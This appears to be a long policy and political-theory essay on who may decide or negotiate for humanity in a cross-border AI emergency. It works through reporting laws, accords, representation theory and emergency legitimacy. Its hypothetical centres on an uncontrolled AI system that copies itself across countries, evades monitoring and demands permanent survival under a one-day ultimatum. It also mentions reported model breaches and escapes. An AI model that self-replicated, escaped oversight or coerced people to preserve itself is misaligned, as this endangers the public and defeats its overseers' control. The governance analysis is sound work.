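|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the code | None outside the EU |
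| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if people are in imminent danger | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | None |
| US federal law | No general duty on AI developers | None | None |

The EU has the most international arrangement of the four. Its reporting duty applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market, including foreign ones, and the AI Office can pass a warning to any of the 27 member states. The code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets the deadlines. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a model copying its own weights to another computer.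 In the example, the harm reaches forty countries in two days. Even if the Medicare breach had fallen under these rules, OpenAI would have had to report it to the AI Office but not to the Australian government.

California's law expressly counts loss of control as a critical safety incident, but only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach injured nobody and would probably not have qualified. The law allows California's officials to pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. It does not list foreign governments, so a warning to State D would have to go through Washington.

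The US government has chosen voluntary arrangements. In June 2026 the president ordered a voluntary scheme that lets the government examine advanced models before release, and in September he endorsed what he called corporate "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

A domestic reporting law can still help foreigners indirectly. Article 4 treats the organs of a province or federal unit as organs of the whole state. If a developer tells California's emergency office that copies of its system are spreading abroad, an injured state could argue that the United States now knows and that its duty to warn has begun. Lawyers would dispute this because the Articles deal with conduct, not knowledge. The official who reads the report may also not know whom to call abroad. A clause requiring the office to alert affected states would be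 much safer than relying on an argument in court years later.

### Promises made to the public

Companies have also made promises that no law required of them. The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump on 29 September 2026. The one-page text gives its aim as "a positive future for the American people and the world", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company undertakes to do four things:

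1. Monitor its models during training and use, and ensure that they do not break into computer systems.
2. Give an internal team the job of checking that the controls work.
3. Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess them.
4. Put an independent committee of its board in charge of overseeing the results.

The first of these would have covered the Medicare breach. Under the accord, the company's staff, auditor and board would hear of such a failure, but none of the four measures requires the company to tell the victim or the victim's government. The accord also creates no common government-appointed auditor, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out.

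A company needs no mandate to be careful for the world's benefit, and the accord can be welcomed on that basis, but it does not allow the signatories to act in the world's name. Trump can represent the United States, but his signature adds little here because the text lists what companies will do. A binding declaration would need a clear and specific promise by the United States to another state, and the accord contains none. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". State D could remind him of that statement but could not use it as the basis for a lawsuit.

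The Paris Call for AI safety and security of 9 November 2026 offers State D more. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) lists the first signatories:

- The heads of state or government of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway.
- The leaders of ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.
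- Four civil society organisations: AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero and SaferAI.

The US Treasury secretary attended the meeting, but the United States, China, Google and Meta were not among these signatories. Later in November, French President Emmanuel Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

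ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that the signatories promise to strengthen early warning and the reporting of serious incidents, including possible losses of control, and to study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. Developers promise to build ways of shutting their systems down. Governments promise to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. These commitments come close to what State D would ask for, but a promise to strengthen or study something is hard to break. The commitments as reported name no office that must receive a warning and no deadline for sending one. The French group CeSIA says the declaration lacks teeth, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026).

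Macron has since argued that companies should have to accept the declaration's principles before they can sell in a market. This condition would give developers a strong reason to comply, although each government would have to write it into its own law.

Executives signed the Paris declaration alongside presidents and prime ministers, but each executive signed only for their own company. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) states that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, which undercuts any signatory who might later claim to decide for everyone.

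Employees of AI companies signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", but they cannot normally commit their employers, and the public has not chosen them to represent it. Their knowledge still makes them valuable witnesses, especially when management has reasons to stay silent. During an event, an employee who knew that copies had reached State D would do more good by telling someone there than by signing a letter. Under the Paris declaration, governments plan secure channels through which employees can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. Opening those channels to employees in other countries would help.

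### Whether companies must act first

The practical argument for letting companies decide in the first hours is that only the developer can see the event at hour 0. In the Medicare case, the portal's operator had apparently noticed nothing in twelve weeks, and the warning, once it arrived, took nine days to move through the government. A developer that waited that long for instructions would lose the whole period in which the system was still easy to stop.

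This argument is convincing for the developer's own machines. A company does not need a mandate from humanity to end its own training run, and at hour 0 it should do so without waiting for a meeting. The argument is much weaker for cutting off cloud services in State D. The developer knows how the system spreads, but it does not know which hospitals there have working generators, and State D's officials do. If only one party can see the danger, it has good reason to tell the others quickly, but seeing the danger does not entitle it to choose which of them should bear the harm.

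Doctors do operate on unconscious patients, and State D may be unable to answer in time, so defenders of the companies could fairly argue for an exception, but only a narrow one. The doctor does what cannot wait and leaves the rest until the patient wakes up. Similarly, a developer could take the mildest step that would slow the spread, preferably a reversible one, and keep trying to reach State D. The developer also has interests that a good doctor does not. It may face lawsuits over the escape, and the containment measure that is cheapest for the company may be the most expensive for State D.

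A duty to inform also has drawbacks. Early reports are often wrong, and a public alert could reveal an unrepaired weakness to attackers. If developers reported every minor deviation to every government, officials would stop reading the reports. Keeping reports confidential and requiring them only when an incident could spread across borders would reduce these problems, though that threshold would sometimes be wrong.

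At hour 1, the developer's first message could briefly state what the developer can no longer stop, which network addresses the copies are using, what it is unsure about, and what it intends to shut down and when. The developer should send it to State A and directly to the computer emergency teams of the other countries at risk, because State A may not pass it on. State D needs to publish a contact address that someone monitors day and night.

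## Who can claim to speak for humanity

A chief executive can commit a company, and a foreign minister can commit a state, because someone appointed them and can dismiss them. Political theorists call whoever holds these two powers the principal, and the representative the agent. A head of government who announces a shutdown "on behalf of humanity" is claiming more than eight billion principals, but those people could not appoint the speaker to this role and cannot dismiss the speaker from it. Disagreement among them would matter less if they had a procedure for doing so, since elections settle who speaks for voters in a democracy even when those voters disagree.

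### What makes someone a representative

Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) is the usual starting point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* explains that two of Pitkin's tests concern a representative's formal position. Authorisation is the process that gives someone the role, and accountability is the ability of the represented to punish a representative who ignores them. Nobody meets either test as a representative of humanity.

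Pitkin put more weight on what representatives do. She described representation as acting "in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them", a phrase that Saward (2006) quotes and criticises in *The Representative Claim*. A scientist who promptly warned every country would be acting in people's interests. Being responsive is harder, because the scientist would need a way to learn what people in State D want and would have to be willing to change course if they objected.

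The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes seven ways besides elections to hold people who act internationally to account, which Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane listed in 2005. They work through superiors, supervising organisations, funders, courts, markets, peers and reputation. Most would take effect only after the emergency, and people in State D control few of them. Jane Mansbridge suggests relying less on punishment and more on choosing an agent who already wants what the principal wants, and who then explains each decision. That would suit a forty-eight-hour emergency well if the people affected had any part in choosing the agent.

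Andrew Rehfeld argued in 2006 that someone is a representative if the relevant audience accepts them as one, even if the people represented have not authorised them. A dictator's ambassador represents a country at the UN because other governments accept the ambassador, whatever the population thinks. This account describes diplomacy accurately without implying that the arrangement is just. The relevant audience is harder to identify when someone claims to represent humanity. If an AI system would deal only with a particular billionaire, that billionaire might count as humanity's representative to the system on Rehfeld's account, but everyone else would still have no reason to obey the billionaire.

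Saward treats representation as a claim that people make and audiences accept or reject. In his terms, the head of government on television claims to represent a humanity that wants the shutdown. The eight billion actual people may not match her description, and they can always answer, as Saward puts it, "who are you to tell me what I want?" He also warns that such claims can silence the people they describe. In the four-state example this could literally happen, because the measure announced in humanity's name would cut off many of the services through which people in State D could object.

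In *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation*, Fossen amends Saward's theory by distinguishing acting for people from portraying them as something. The distinction helps describe scientists and campaigners, who often portray humanity as in danger without acting for anyone. The head of government does both, and viewers may accept her portrayal without accepting her right to act.

Saward offers his theory mainly as a tool of analysis, so it does not settle which claims people ought to accept. The political theorist Laura Montanaro is more willing to judge. She argues that self-appointed representatives, such as the charity Oxfam when it presses for fair trade rules on behalf of the world's poor, can represent others democratically, though they do not always do so. Saward points out in *Liminal representation* that even a self-appointed representative depends on recognition by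 others. Oxfam's donors can stop giving if they dislike what it does, but the poor people it speaks for cannot put that pressure on it. An organisation that had spent years consulting people in State D would have a better claim to speak about their hospitals than one new to the country, but it would still have no power to agree to a blackout on their behalf.

### Whether everyone affected should have a say

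Under the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces the idea to a maxim in the law code of the Roman emperor Justinian. It illustrates the principle with a novel in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet, which gives some regions a milder climate and others worse storms. American voters might approve, but under the principle the people facing the storms should have a say too. By the same reasoning, patients in State D should have a say before State A cuts off the computers their hospitals use.

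*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (Lagerspetz, 2015) describes a problem that the philosopher Robert Goodin identified in 2007 with the obvious version of the principle. Who is affected often depends on which option the deciders choose. In the four-state example, cutting off the cloud services may harm patients who would otherwise have been safe, while waiting may harm people in countries the system has not yet reached. If only the people whom the actual decision affects may vote, State A would need to know the result before it could list the voters.

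Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. Since people could always spend the same money or time on something else, this means almost everybody. He concludes that, ideally, almost everyone alive would have "a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere". He accepts that this is impractical and wants institutions to come as close to it as they can.

Lagerspetz objects that this defeats the principle's purpose. People wanted it to show where one group's right to decide ends and another's begins, but Goodin's version contains no boundaries. If the whole world cannot vote, it does not follow that the next largest group should. Including too many people can also be unfair. Goodin thinks including unaffected people is harmless because they would vote at random and cancel one another out. Lagerspetz replies that people also vote on prejudices and trivial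 interests, so a million unaffected voters could easily outvote a thousand whose lives depend on the result.

State D's patients would have good reason to share that worry, but nobody could hold a world vote in forty-eight hours anyway. Fung and Gray describe weaker forms of the principle that are more useful in an emergency, such as giving affected people a right to speak or requiring decision-makers to review the effects on those without a vote. State A could then ask State D's health ministry which services must stay up, and record its reasons if it overrode the answer. Some versions also give more influence to people with more at stake, which would favour the patients over cloud customers who might lose an evening's television.

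Future generations fit none of these versions easily. Lagerspetz notes that unborn people cannot authorise anyone. Someone who speaks for them may make a decision morally better, but unborn people still take no part in it. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, argues that we cannot affect people who live several generations from now, so excluding them does not breach the principle. A common reason for this view is that today's choices change which individuals are born. But this offers little reassurance in an event that might end humanity, because the decision could determine whether there are any future people at all.

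### The candidates

Several kinds of people might step forward in a grave event.

| Candidate | Who authorised the candidate | Who can remove the candidate | Whom the candidate leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of a powerful state | National voters, a parliament or a ruling party | Usually the same people | Foreigners, and stateless residents without a vote |
| UN Secretary-General | The General Assembly, on the Security Council's recommendation | Nobody under any express rule, though governments can refuse a second term | Stateless people, and people whose governments ignore them |
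| Scientists | Usually nobody; sometimes an official body | An employer or that body | People who object on grounds of values |
| Religious leader | A church or tradition | Depends on the religion | Other faiths and non-believers |
| Company head | The company's board | The board | Most of the people whom its products affect |
| Signatories of an open letter | Themselves | Nobody, but they can withdraw their names | Everyone who did not sign |
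| Randomly selected global assembly | The organisers of the lottery | The organisers | People whom the organisers could not reach |

Future generations have not authorised any of these candidates and cannot remove them. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, but living ministers appoint the commissioner.

Leaders of powerful states have an advantage over everyone else in the table because they can often deliver what they promise, though mostly only where their own states' companies and agencies are concerned. The leaders of China and the United States together govern only about a fifth of the world's people, and many of the rest would distrust a joint announcement by the two countries that build most of the leading AI systems. Small island states have shown in climate talks that governments with little power can speak with strong moral authority, though this does not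 let them commit anyone else.

The Secretary-General has the widest formal backing, and one holder of the office has already spoken for the planet. In 1977 Kurt Waldheim recorded a message for the Voyager spacecraft, sending greetings "on behalf of the people of our planet". A greeting commits nobody to anything, so his lack of a mandate hardly mattered. (It later emerged that he had concealed parts of his wartime service in the German army.)

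The UN Charter makes the Secretary-General the organisation's chief administrative officer and lets the holder bring threats to peace before the Security Council, which claims to act on the members' behalf. It also forbids the Secretary-General to take instructions from any government, which would help someone carrying a message for humanity. That independence is limited because governments decide on reappointment, and the United States blocked a second term for Boutros Boutros-Ghali in 1996. The Secretary-General's backing also comes from governments, and some people have no government of their own in the General Assembly. They include the inhabitants of Taiwan and stateless people, for whom the UN refugee agency advocates. The agency counts more than four million stateless people and believes the real number is higher.

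Scientists have the best claim to be heard on how the system is spreading. The General Assembly appointed the forty experts on the UN's scientific panel on AI to assess evidence, so they have a limited mandate. It does not extend to deciding whether faster containment justifies deaths in State D's hospitals, a question that a panel of nurses might answer just as well.

Religious leaders can reach people who ignore both scientists and governments. Cardinals elect the pope, nobody can depose him, and most of the world's roughly 1.4 billion Catholics have no vote. Many people outside the Catholic Church may still accept what he says, and on Saward's account their acceptance gives some support to his claim to speak for them. A joint statement by leaders of several religions would reach more people. But some believers would reject their own leader's signature, and people without a religion would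 have no leader among the signatories.

The head of an AI company answers to a much smaller group than the public. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, then took him back within five days after investors pressed for his return and most of the staff threatened to leave. The public had no part in either decision. A chief executive who negotiated for humanity would also have a conflict of interest, because the negotiations would in effect cover the company's liability.

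An open letter shows only what its signatories think. In October 2025 a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence drew more than 100,000 signatures, roughly one for every 80,000 people alive. People who sign a text do not authorise its organisers to negotiate a different one. But if a leader has announced that humanity agrees on something, a letter from even a few thousand objectors can disprove the claim.

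A randomly selected assembly comes closest to resembling the world's population. Before the 2021 climate conference in Glasgow, the organisers of the Global Assembly chose a hundred places by a lottery weighted by population. Local groups recruited candidates near each place, and a second lottery picked a hundred members who roughly matched humanity in age, sex, education and region. The members deliberated online for about eleven weeks.

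A lottery gives ordinary people a chance to serve that elections rarely do, but it does not by itself give them power. A jury can convict because a law gives juries that power, and no law gave the assembly's hundred members power over the other eight billion people. An assembly also could not be recruited in a day, so it would do more good before a crisis, by advising governments on questions such as whether anyone should ever negotiate with an AI system, and on what conditions. Governments could then adopt that advice, and a negotiator would have more than a guess about what the public would accept.

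### Astronauts and extraterrestrial signals

Article V of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to regard astronauts as "envoys of mankind in outer space". The United Nations General Assembly adopted the treaty's text in December 1966, and states began signing it the next month. An envoy normally carries messages or negotiates, but the rest of the article mentions neither task. It requires states to help astronauts in distress, return them safely to the state where their spacecraft is registered, and report dangers to astronauts' lives or health. Astronauts must also help one another.

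The Outer Space Treaty calls astronauts "envoys of mankind", which gives states a reason to rescue a rival's crew. Under Article VIII, however, the crew remain under the jurisdiction of the state that registered their spacecraft. The Apollo 11 astronauts left a plaque on the Moon, next to an American flag, saying that they came in peace "for all mankind", but they could not have signed a treaty on mankind's behalf. Calling someone humanity's envoy in an AI emergency would by itself give that person no more power than the astronauts had.

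Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty would be more useful to copy. It makes states responsible for what private companies do in space and requires states to authorise and continuously supervise that activity. State A has no such general responsibility for its AI developer, although the developer's product may reach far more people than a satellite does.

Astronomers have had to consider a closer parallel, which is how to answer a message addressed to everyone. The current rules are in the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), which replaced a 2010 version. Scientists who find a possible signal should first have others check it independently. Once it is confirmed, they should promptly tell the public, other scientists and the UN Secretary-General. They should not reply while international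 consultations are under way on whether to answer and what to say.

The consultations should take place through the UN and "other broadly representative international bodies". Under the 2010 version, scientists were supposed to seek the consent of a broadly representative body, but the new text calls only for consultations. The principles leave the procedure to a separate agreement, so they do not specify who votes, what majority is needed or who drafts the reply. *SETI and Democracy* (2020) discusses what a process for deciding on a reply might involve and how people might come to see it as legitimate.

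The International Academy of Astronautics (2026) says in a press release that the decision to reply to an extraterrestrial signal belongs to all of humanity. More than 350 researchers took part in revising the principles, but the academy is a non-governmental organisation and cannot stop anyone with a large transmitter from replying. In 2012 a television channel used the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico to beam thousands of Twitter messages into space as a "reply" to an unexplained signal from 1977. The rule on replies did not strictly apply, because nobody had confirmed that the signal was extraterrestrial. The principles also do not cover messages sent before a signal is confirmed.

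The astronomers' rule of sending nothing until everyone has consulted is sensible for their problem because waiting does little harm. A reply would probably take years to arrive, and another decade of consultation is unlikely to matter to the sender. In an AI emergency, people may die because of a delay, so the same rule could be the worst available policy. It still makes sense to separate announcing a message from answering it, because people can verify a message and share it widely before deciding who may reply.

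### An offer with a one-day deadline

Suppose that at hour 50 of the four-state example, newspapers and foreign ministries around the world receive the same message from the uncontrolled system, addressed to "humanity". The system offers to stop disrupting services in all forty countries if humanity lets its copies in States B and C run undisturbed permanently, and it demands an answer within a day.

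Almost anyone may pass the message on. The Secretary-General could send it to every member state, and news agencies could reach Taiwan and people whose governments would rather hide the message. The messenger's main duties are to be accurate and to say how certain it is who sent the message. A criminal could have written it, so the developer should look for evidence in its logs, or ask the sender to prove that it controls the copies by pausing one of them. A messenger can also carry an answer back with permission from whoever wrote it, without needing permission from all of humanity.

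Negotiating starts when somebody discusses or suggests terms, and it can harm others even if nobody promises anything. A careless negotiator might reveal which governments are close to giving in, or treat State D's hospitals as something to trade. Negotiators therefore need a mandate from an identifiable group, which they should name openly. States A and D, with any others that agreed, could appoint a small team and give it written instructions. The team could ask for more time and request a test, such as restoring one hospital's network, without offering anything in return.

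Police forces commonly separate the officer who talks to a hostage-taker from the commander who decides. The officer can truthfully say that someone else must approve each demand, which gains time. A team that cannot make commitments for humanity would have the same advantage. Some governments would refuse to negotiate because talks might reward the threat and give the system time to spread. They could be right, and a team acting for other states would have no authority to restrain them.

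A president who answered "humanity accepts" would be making a promise that nobody could keep, because each government can promise only what its own state will do. State A could promise not to attack the copies, but they are running in States B and C. In State B, the two groups claiming to be the government might give opposite answers. State C's government would have to admit there was a problem before it could accept a solution. Even if every government agreed, a skilled hacker in a fifth country, acting alone, could break the truce.

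A defender of that president might say that the lives saved matter more than the missing mandate. Under a Roman legal doctrine that survives in French and German law, someone who looks after an absent neighbour's affairs without being asked, for example by mending the roof in a storm, may be able to recover the cost. But the helper must act in the neighbour's interests and does not acquire a right to sell the house. By the same reasoning, a group of states could offer a three-day truce that covers only their own agencies, announce it publicly and let other states join or refuse. Such a truce would be a defensible emergency measure even though nobody had authorised it on humanity's behalf.

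The permanent part of the offer is much harder to defend, because a promise never to switch off the copies would mostly bind people not yet born. They could not object before the deadline, and they might later have better ways of dealing with the system than anyone has at hour 50. The states offering the truce should therefore say in the same message that they are not accepting permanent terms and that nobody else can accept them for humanity.

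## What makes authority legitimate in an emergency

States can offer a truce that covers only their own agencies without needing anyone else to obey, but an order to shut down a data centre in another state works only if others obey it. Suppose that at hour 10 an international crisis board of officials and engineers from a dozen states orders the shutdown of a data centre in State C, and State C's government replies that nothing is wrong. Whether State C ought to comply depends on whether the board has a right to decide, but whether it will comply depends largely on whether people there believe the board has that right.

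### The right to rule and the belief in it

Normative and perceived legitimacy can each exist without the other. Max Weber's influential account of legitimacy was about people's beliefs, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* treats it as descriptive.

People can believe in an authority that does not exist. In October 1906 Wilhelm Voigt, a shoemaker with a long criminal record, put on a second-hand captain's uniform and took command of some soldiers he met in Berlin. They never doubted his right to give orders. He led them to the town hall of Köpenick, had the mayor arrested and left with the town's cash. People might also obey a crisis board with an impressive name, even if it had no real authority.

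People can also reject an authority that exists. In September 1957, a federal court order required a high school in Little Rock, Arkansas, to admit nine black pupils. The court had the right to decide, and its decision was just, but the state's governor and much of the white population refused to accept it. President Dwight Eisenhower had to send soldiers to escort the pupils into the school. The crisis board has no soldiers, so it could not enforce a decision in State C this way.

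### Raz: doing better by following

Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify one person in demanding that others submit to his or her will. He answers with the service conception, which holds that authorities exist to serve the people they direct. An authority is normally legitimate if those people act better on the reasons they already have by following its orders than by judging for themselves. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions in this theory, all of which bear on the order to State C.

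The central condition for legitimate authority is that those subject to it act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgment. State C's officials already have reasons to protect their own people and to stop machines on their territory from harming others. If the board has the developer's logs and State C does not, State C will probably do better by switching off the machines the board names than by guessing. But State C's officials know which of their hospitals can manage without cloud services, and they would do worse by obeying the board on that question. The board may therefore have authority over which machines to switch off but not over which hospitals should go without cloud services.

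Raz also accepts that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide well. He was writing about personal autonomy, but a self-governing country could make a similar claim. That claim is strong when the country alone bears the consequences, but much weaker when machines in its data centre are harming forty other countries.

Finally, the order must come from the board's own attempt to weigh the reasons that apply to State C. An order meant to protect the developer's trade secrets would fail this condition even if shutting down were wise.

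In his later work Raz added that subjects must be able to know that an authority is legitimate, meaning that an inquiry suited to the importance of the matter would show it. Kirby argues that Raz's writings conflict on whether subjects must also believe it. If belief is required, State C could escape the board's authority by refusing to read the evidence, but if it is not, the board could be entitled to obedience from officials who see no reason to obey. Placani (2021) doubts that subjects can feasibly meet the knowability condition at all, and a two-day deadline makes it harder. A workable version for emergencies would require the board to offer evidence that State C's own experts can check in the time available, and would hold State C responsible if it declined to look.

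Other critics say that Raz overlooks the special bond between a government and its people. Rondel argues in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* that democratic authority depends on the moral quality of the procedure as well as on good results. If State C's parliament had voted to keep the data centre running, that vote would still have value, even if the board overriding it were better informed.

### Buchanan and Keohane: a standard for global institutions

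In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) argue for a standard of legitimacy less demanding than justice, because people who disagree about justice still need common institutions. They do not require every state's consent, because that would give tyrannies a veto. They presume that an institution needs the continuing consent of democratic states that respect rights, but a few of those states may refuse without making it illegitimate. State C's refusal alone would therefore not make an emergency authority illegitimate, even if State C were a democracy.

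They then propose three criteria:

- **Minimal moral acceptability.** An institution must not persist in violating the least disputed human rights, such as physical security. If the shutdown stopped intensive care in State C and the board kept the order in force after learning this, it would fail.
- **Comparative benefit.** An institution must provide benefits that people could not otherwise get, and its claim weakens if a feasible alternative would do significantly better. If the cloud company could isolate the copies from its head office, the board could hardly defend closing the whole data centre.
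- **Institutional integrity.** An institution's conduct must roughly match its own procedures and goals. Under the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme, Iraq sold oil worth $64.2 billion to pay for food and other humanitarian goods. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks.

The integrity criterion favours bodies that existed before the emergency, because a board that states created at hour 6 would have no past conduct to examine.

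Outsiders usually struggle to check any of this, which is why Buchanan and Keohane also ask for accountability and transparency. Accountability requires standards, information about whether the institution meets them, and someone able to penalize it if it does not. The institution must also be accountable to the right people. Buchanan and Keohane note that the World Bank has long been highly accountable, but mainly to its largest donors. A crisis board that answered only to State A and the developer would have the same defect.

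Transparency requires that information reach the people who judge the institution, in a form they can use without unreasonable effort or expense, and that the institution publicly justify its most consequential decisions. Releasing ten million lines of unexplained logs would help nobody in State C. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds information to someone selling a used car who won't let a mechanic inspect it, which gives buyers good reason to assume the worst.

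They treat their criteria as presumptions, so an institution that fails one or two may still be legitimate if there is no workable alternative, if doing without it would be bad enough, and if it has the resources and the will to correct the fault. The board's defenders would certainly invoke this exception. They should then have to say what the board will correct, and by when.

Keohane later adapted the standard to places that lack both a strong government and a genuine democratic public. State B, where two groups claim to govern, might be such a place.

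### Scharpf: participation and results

Fritz Scharpf, a political scientist who wrote mainly about European integration, distinguished two sources of legitimacy. Decisions have input legitimacy when they reflect what the people want, as expressed through participation, and output legitimacy when they solve people's problems.

The board has little input legitimacy in State C, because nobody there chose it and the government rejects it. It would have more if State C had earlier joined a treaty setting up the board. The board's output legitimacy might be excellent, since the order could stop harm in forty countries. But at hour 10 nobody has seen any results, so the board is asking people to trust a forecast. The results may also benefit everyone except State C, which loses its data centre.

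In *International authority and the emergency problematique*, Kreuder-Sonnen (2019) accepts that good results can make up for lost participation, provided the measure is a last resort and nothing less harmful would achieve the same effect. He thinks this can justify only truly exceptional measures, and that permanent powers need at least some democratic legitimacy.

### The emergency argument, premise by premise

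A leader who orders a shutdown without a mandate will usually give some version of this argument:

1. The harm is grave and near.
2. Ordinary procedure is too slow to prevent it.
3. One body can act in time.
4. Therefore that body may decide for everyone.

**The harm is grave and near.** Somebody has to certify this, and few people want to question it in a crisis. Kreuder-Sonnen quotes a Colombian diplomat who sat on the Security Council in 2001 on its response to the 11 September attacks: "Who would dare to say anything in that moment?" In the four-state example, the developer holds most of the evidence, but its judgement may be poor, as OpenAI's was in June 2026 when its on-call staff saw no need to stop the test run. A developer also has an interest in playing down an escape because it may have to pay for the damage. It might instead exaggerate the harm, since a government order would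 shift some of the blame.

Other people can certify parts of the emergency. State D knows that its own networks are failing, and data-centre operators can see that unfamiliar programs are running. Only linking the two and forecasting what the system will do next depend heavily on the developer's logs and models. Outside reviewers should examine those logs and models, and they need access before anything goes wrong. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI after the July incident, three times as long as the example allows. Reviewers who already knew the systems might give a rough opinion within hours. If the developer refused them access, governments should discount its reassurances, although secrecy alone would not prove an emergency. The body that gains power from the emergency should not certify it.

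**Ordinary procedure is too slow.** This is true of treaty negotiations and probably of most formal votes. The Security Council moved fast after 11 September, but its main counter-terrorism resolution still took more than two weeks. A telephone call to State D's health ministry, however, is not too slow. Governments can also make this premise true through neglect, by declining for years to agree on a faster procedure. The premise applies only to steps that cannot wait. Disconnecting machines for a day might qualify, but erasing their disks rarely would.

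**One body can act in time.** This could mean that at least one body can, or that only one can. If State A's agency, the cloud company and State C's engineers could each disconnect the machines, that ability would not determine which of them should. Acting in time may also fail to stop the harm. OpenAI's own shutdown in July at first missed a related version of the model. If the board closed State C's data centre while copies kept running in State B, State C might suffer the disruption for almost no benefit.

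The premises do not establish that the body may decide for everyone, even if they are all true. Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", which is assuming that an institution has a duty because it has the resources and nobody else is acting. Inferring a right from an ability is at least as risky. The argument needs a further premise, that whoever can prevent grave harm in time may decide for all the people affected. That premise would entitle a criminal gang whose hackers could prevent the harm to govern every affected country until the danger passed.

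A crisis board could defensibly claim a limited power to take the least harmful step that cannot wait. Maritime law gives a ship's captain a similar power. In a storm, the captain may throw some merchants' cargo overboard to save the ship, and everyone whose property survives then shares the loss. The captain already commanded the ship before the storm, may sacrifice only what the danger requires, and may have to show a court afterwards that the danger was real.

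Defenders of the broader conclusion can appeal to the need for coordination. Suppose State A cuts network links while State B restores backups and the developer tries to keep a few copies running to study them. Together they might do more damage than any one plan would alone, so everybody has some reason to follow a single plan, even a mediocre one. Buchanan and Keohane take coordination seriously, but they point out that global institutions are unlike the rule about which side of the road to drive on. Different plans harm different people, so State D may want a single plan and still object to one that blacks out its hospitals. The need to coordinate therefore supports the authority of a body that states agreed on beforehand more than that of whoever acts first.

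### How emergency powers arise and whether they end

International organisations have gained power by appealing to emergencies. Kreuder-Sonnen calls such gains authority leaps. An authority leap is sudden and public, unlike the slow, almost unnoticed way bureaucracies also expand, and its defenders argue that it is necessary. The organisation takes on new functions and restricts the rights of the states or people under it. Few organisations have written rules for emergencies, so they usually act informally and insist that everything is normal.

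His 2019 article and a later essay, E-International Relations' *International Organizations’ Emergency Powers*, describe the following cases, among others:

| Organisation and crisis | What it did | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council, terrorism after 2001 | Imposed general laws on all states, with no end date | Became normal practice, with similar resolutions in 2004, 2014 and 2017 |
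| UN Security Council, terrorism after 2001 | Put sanctions on listed individuals who had no legal remedy | Partly rolled back after years of protest and litigation |
| WHO, SARS in 2003 | Issued travel warnings without the affected states' consent | Member states wrote many of the new powers into permanent rules |
| WHO, swine flu in 2009 | Declared a pandemic and took emergency measures | A backlash led to several restrictions |
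| European Commission, European Central Bank and International Monetary Fund, euro crisis from 2010 | Attached far-reaching domestic reforms to rescue loans | Largely still in place in 2019 |

Kreuder-Sonnen argues that these leaps happen only if the most powerful members at least accept them. The United States, with occasional British help, drafted the 2001 resolution that imposed counter-terrorism laws on every state. The text drew on a treaty that only a minority of UN members had ratified. The resolution placed almost no burden on the United States, but governments in some smaller developing countries used the new laws against domestic opponents. By the same logic, a crisis board could give orders to State C much more easily than to State A, where the developer is.

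An organisation's powerful members tend to benefit from its new emergency powers and can often block attempts to remove those powers. Each use sets a precedent, and courts hesitate to strike down measures that may be necessary. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen's *WHO decides on the exception?* describes a further risk, called the emergency trap. An organisation with emergency powers has fewer obstacles to treating the next problem as a global threat, and more reason to do so.

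Rollback does happen, and Kreuder-Sonnen later developed a theory to explain when. He thinks it depends on which side can persuade others that the measures are, or are not, proportionate. This is easier for supporters if people still feel the crisis intensely and the measures seem to have worked, and easier for opponents if the measures violate widely accepted individual rights.

The two Security Council cases are a good comparison because the same powerful states wanted to keep both powers. The general laws mainly interfered with state sovereignty, and objections to them faded. The sanctions lists froze named people's assets without a hearing. In 2008 the EU's highest court struck down European measures implementing the lists, and the Security Council later accepted limits.

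If the theory is right, a power to shut down data centres would probably become permanent. It would burden states and companies more visibly than individuals, and people might fear AI systems long after an event ended, particularly if the first shutdown seemed to succeed. But the theory rests on only six cases, and Kreuder-Sonnen says researchers still do not know when organisations resort to emergency powers.

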